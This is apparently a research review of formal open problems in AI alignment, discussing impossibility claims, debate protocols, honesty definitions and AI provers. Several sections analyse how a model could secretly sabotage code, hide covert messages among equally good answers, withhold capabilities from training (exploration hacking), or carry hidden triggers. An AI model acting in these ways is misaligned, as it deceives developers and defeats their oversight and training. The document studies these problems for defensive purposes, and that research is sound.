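| The acceptable error rate approaches zero as systems become more capable | A short deduction from assumptions about risk | That society's tolerance for catastrophe really does fall to zero |
| Nobody can provide examples of a safety rule without first listing every case | None | The whole claim |

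The argument from measure zero is weak because training does not pick policies at random. Lines through the origin also have measure zero among all straight lines, but anyone can draw one by setting the intercept to zero. Yao's stated assumptions already include that the error rate approaches zero. The last claim, which Yao calls the foundation of the argument, is false for many rules, because people can label examples of things they cannot define, such as buses.

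*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) contains no theorems of its own. Its claim that alignment is not solvable relies on results by others, including Ball and colleagues, Yao, and the 2021 paper *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Großmann's case is more careful than his title suggests. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable, but argues that the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee. That is reasonable for a method that has to certify any system in any setting, but a developer needs a guarantee only for the system it plans to release.

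The claim that alignment is not sufficient does not depend on impossibility theorems. Großmann cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He admits that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the studies cannot show that aligned agents form misaligned groups.

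His argument about scale, that rare failures add up over many uses, is stronger. But a proof that perfect alignment is impossible would not establish how many failures are tolerable. That depends on how much harm each failure can do.

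## Listed questions that still need a formal statement

Capping the harm from each failure does not protect a developer from an AI system that never visibly fails. Suppose a model writes code for a company, and many versions of each program would earn full marks. The model could always choose a version that leaves a small opening for a later attack. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. It is one of several questions on AISI's list that still need a formal definition before anyone can prove an answer.

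### Using the freedom among good answers

Let R(x, y), a number between 0 and 1, be the visible reward for giving answer y to question x. Pfau and Irving assume that the model's average reward is close to the best an efficient system can achieve, and that the model also has one of two hidden aims:

- to score well on a secret reward S;
- to send a covert message by choosing among the good answers.

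A choice among eight equally good answers can carry three bits, so 100 such choices can carry 300 bits. A solution would be a game whose approximate equilibria block one of these aims and keep the average reward within ε of its previous value.

One obvious remedy uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of k bits. The developer accepts only answers whose string is all zeros, which leaves the model fewer answers to choose from. But AISI points out that the model can keep rewording a given answer until it passes. For k = 20, about one text in a million passes. An answer with 25 places where either of two synonyms works has about 34 million wordings, so around 32 of them should pass. A larger k would prevent this, but Pfau and Irving think it might have to be in the thousands, and then even an honest model could not find an acceptable answer in a reasonable time.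 The hash should apply only to the choices that matter, but someone would first have to define which choices those are.

They propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers evil.
2. Alice answers the question, and wins if the rule does not label her answer evil.
3. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and is not evil under his rule.

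With unlimited computing power and eight equally good answers, Bob does best to approve one at random and label the others evil. Alice has to choose at random too, because Bob would never approve an answer she favoured. If every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar reward, at least half of Alice's answers will be good.

A commenter objected that the game could make a harmless model worse, since Bob can label harmless answers evil and so push Alice towards bad ones. The reply was that the game might still stop a model from coordinating its bad answers. If a plan needs the same flaw in 20 separate answers, and each has it half the time, the plan succeeds about once in a million. This defends well against slow sabotage but doesn't help where one flaw is enough. "Near" also has no definition yet, and no real system could choose at random from all the good programs. Pfau and Irving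 suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, but do not prove what would happen in that version.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, define a similar problem without citing the earlier post. Let Φ measure success at the task and Ψ success at the hidden aim. The agent chooses a strategy that maximises

E[Φ + λΨ], subject to E[Φ] ≥ γ,

where λ is how much it cares about the hidden aim and γ is the lowest acceptable performance. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance is to blame. They measure this kind of influence by how many bits the debate reveals about a hidden fact, beyond what the question itself reveals.

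A theorist could work with this definition, but zero bits would be the wrong target. In another of their examples, a program searches a list at random and returns the first marked item it finds. One half of the list has three times as many marked items as the other, so the result is a good clue to which half has more, even though the program has no hidden aim. A definition of unexploitable search has to separate what the task itself reveals from what the agent adds.

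### Many reports, one source

If nine witnesses are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. If all nine repeat the same newspaper story, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Even with just a 10% chance that they all rely on one such story, adding witnesses can never reduce the majority's error rate below 2%.

AISI's worry about evidence from AI systems also applies to human judges, who tend to share biases. Prover-estimator debate relies on s-supportedness, an assumption of independent evidence, and AISI asks whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

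One candidate condition, weaker than full independence, is that no two reports have correlated errors. With 100 reports that are each right 80% of the time, Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that half or more are wrong to about 1.8%. Full independence would put it below one in a billion. The weaker condition is still useful, but both conditions depend on some account of how the reports could have turned out differently, which the documents alone do not provide. If an AI system chose which reports to show, the account has to include that choice.

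Li and colleagues avoid probabilities of this kind, but their lower bound on the number of human checks assumes that the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different. If 100 sub-claims reduce to the same question, one check settles them all. But "different" only means that the questions are different strings. Sixty-six papers based on the same faulty survey would count as 66 different questions, and a person who checked one paper might not notice the fault.

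AISI also asks whether debate itself could settle if evidence is independent. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice could add the claim that no two of the 66 papers share a source. A single exception among the 2,145 pairs would make this claim false, so checking it pair by pair would far exceed any reasonable sensitivity limit. A better claim would be that no source is shared by more than 16 papers, since it takes 17 errors to overturn her conclusion. She would still need to split that claim into parts that a person can judge.

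### Honest but wrong

The main theorem on prover-estimator debate is about correctness, so it gives no guarantee on questions that the system cannot answer. For these, AISI would like a guarantee of honesty, meaning that debate returns the system's real best guess even if that guess is wrong. It hopes that this weaker goal would need less stability and less computing power.

Its draft definition concerns M(x), the full human-checkable computation on a question x. Roughly, a system is honest if no small circuit can tell correct runs of M(x) from incorrect ones with more than a slight advantage, of order ε, over chance. The circuits are "𝒜-circuits", which presumably means they can use the prover's abilities. Suppose someone asks a system for the last digit of the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048, and it guesses 3. If neither the system nor any small circuit can factor the number, the answer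 can be honest even if it is wrong.

The draft needs work in at least three places. "Chance" is ambiguous, because if 96% of runs are correct, a circuit that always answers "correct" is right 96% of the time without detecting anything. The draft also does not specify where the correct runs come from. If they must be the system's own, a system that reverses every answer it knows has no correct runs to compare, and passes. Comparing its runs with runs of M that use true answers would fix this, since a wrong answer to an easy question would then be detectable. The size limit on the circuits determines how much the system is assumed to know. If the limit is too low, lies pass as honest mistakes, and if it is too high, ignorance counts as lying.

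A good definition would still leave the problem of exploitable search. In the bridge example, everything the debater says could be honest.

### Good answers that training never sees

Exploration hacking works because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model tries. If a model gives a certain good answer once in a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the answer never appears. AISI asks for a debate protocol that provably stops models from exploiting this.

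The most detailed definition comes from Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*. They start with a set Π\* of policies that developers hope training will reach. A response to a prompt is a target if some policy in Π\* would give it with probability at least α. A policy outside Π\* is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

1. On a non-negligible share of training prompts, it almost never gives a target response.
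2. It is capable of giving one, because either a similar prompt or a small change to its weights would make it do so.

Jang and colleagues call the two tests of capability "possible heuristics" and invite improvements. The test based on weights is flawed because, in a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes which other policies count as close without changing the behaviour. The threshold α is also a problem. If every policy in Π\* spreads the same good answer evenly over a million wordings, no wording has a probability above one in a million, so there may be no targets. A better definition would group responses by meaning, as a useful hash would have to.

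The two conditions also leave out motive, although Jang and colleagues' informal definition says that the agent acts "strategically". A chess program that could play a strong opening but never tries it, out of habit, would meet both conditions. Motive hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether training has reached the model's full ability. It matters more for AISI's request, because a proof about incentives covers a model that withholds answers for a reason but may not cover one that does so from habit.

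AISI suggests letting debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but not the best available. If one debater held back part of a good argument, the other could earn reward by supplying it. This would fail if both wanted to hide the same thing, a risk that Pfau and Irving also see in their own game.

### Finding the input that gives a model away

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving et al., 2025) asks how to find a context B in which a model behaves badly, given a related context A in which it behaves well. The problem assumes that the model in some sense "knows" about B. One example is a debater that systematically avoids one counterargument and so behaves well in every debate that anyone sees. The paper calls the problem "frustratingly concrete" because anyone can confirm a solution by running the model on B.

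The simplest formal version is to find any string B such that the model's output on B is bad. This has a trivial solution, because people can jailbreak almost any model into producing bad outputs, and every current model would probably count as misaligned under this definition. One commenter cited scaling laws showing that an attacker who controls the internal representation of a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate.

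Commenters suggested two ways to exclude jailbreaks. One is to require that the model keep choosing bad actions, not just produce one bad sentence, but a strong jailbreak could also start a long run of bad actions. The other is to allow only input text that the model finds plausible. That would exclude many jailbreaks, but it could also exclude the case Matolcsi worried about, in which the trigger is the prime factors of RSA-2048, because the factors look like hundreds of random digits to a model that cannot factor the number. A third commenter wanted the model to find the scenario believable and to reason as it would in a real one. This is closer to what people mean, but "as it would in a real one" also needs a definition.

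AISI suggests that theorists could avoid some of this by modelling an AI system as a small circuit that calls on other functions nobody fully understands, and looking for a non-trivial case in which finding bad contexts is possible. Most encryption needs large circuits, so a small circuit may have less room to hide a trigger. Experimenters can also make progress without a general definition of "bad", because they can choose which behaviour to test for. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a benchmark for methods that modify a context to bring out a chosen behaviour.

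### What AI provers change

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees and credited an AI model with the main ideas. Both problems had precise statements long before any AI system worked on them. AISI's question about whether building the estimator must take exponential time is nearly as precise, and a theorist could finish formalizing it and give it to an AI system today. The theorist could also ask the system about independence of evidence, but would then have to judge whether the system's definition was the right one.

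A short search in early December 2026 found no listed alignment problem that an AI system had solved on its own. The closest case is Duclaux and colleagues' work on the listed problems about programs that read each other's code. AI agents wrote most of the Lean formalisation for that work.

Two other papers describe a similar division of labour. Lechner and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm proof ideas and examples for their theory of learning from debate, then wrote and checked the proofs themselves. Much of the paper's value lies in its definition of the learning problem, which shows how many mistakes a judge's errors can cause. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels need cause only slightly more than k extra mistakes. In learning from debate, k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of dk mistakes, where d is the number that the best deterministic learner would make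 with a perfect judge. Guan and colleagues used AI for much of their code and for drafting, but write that the model and construction "were developed solely by the authors".

AI systems can also work on alignment without a definition if they have a score to improve. Anthropic asked AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, as measured by benchmarks. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is progress on those failures, but a benchmark can replace a definition only where it measures what people think it measures.

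Precisely stated problems are becoming less useful for recruiting people. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that an MIT student and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system separately gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the same question in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart. A newcomer who spends a year on a fully stated problem now risks having someone using AI solve it first. Resolution's view that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics suggests that lists should ask for more definitions and give examples that any acceptable definition has to handle.

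AI provers also make it more important to check that a formal statement captures the intended question, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Generations of complexity theorists had already settled what VP ≠ VNP meant, whereas a new alignment conjecture is checked only by its authors, any referees and whoever else reads it closely. Readers of ARC's conjecture tested its wording in the comments, but Dunbar and Aaronson's version for neural networks appeared in print with what looks like a trivial counterexample, which an AI prover might well have found in minutes. Authors could use AI provers to look for trivial solutions before publication, but someone who understands the original concern would still have to decide whether each solution exposes a bad definition or answers the question.
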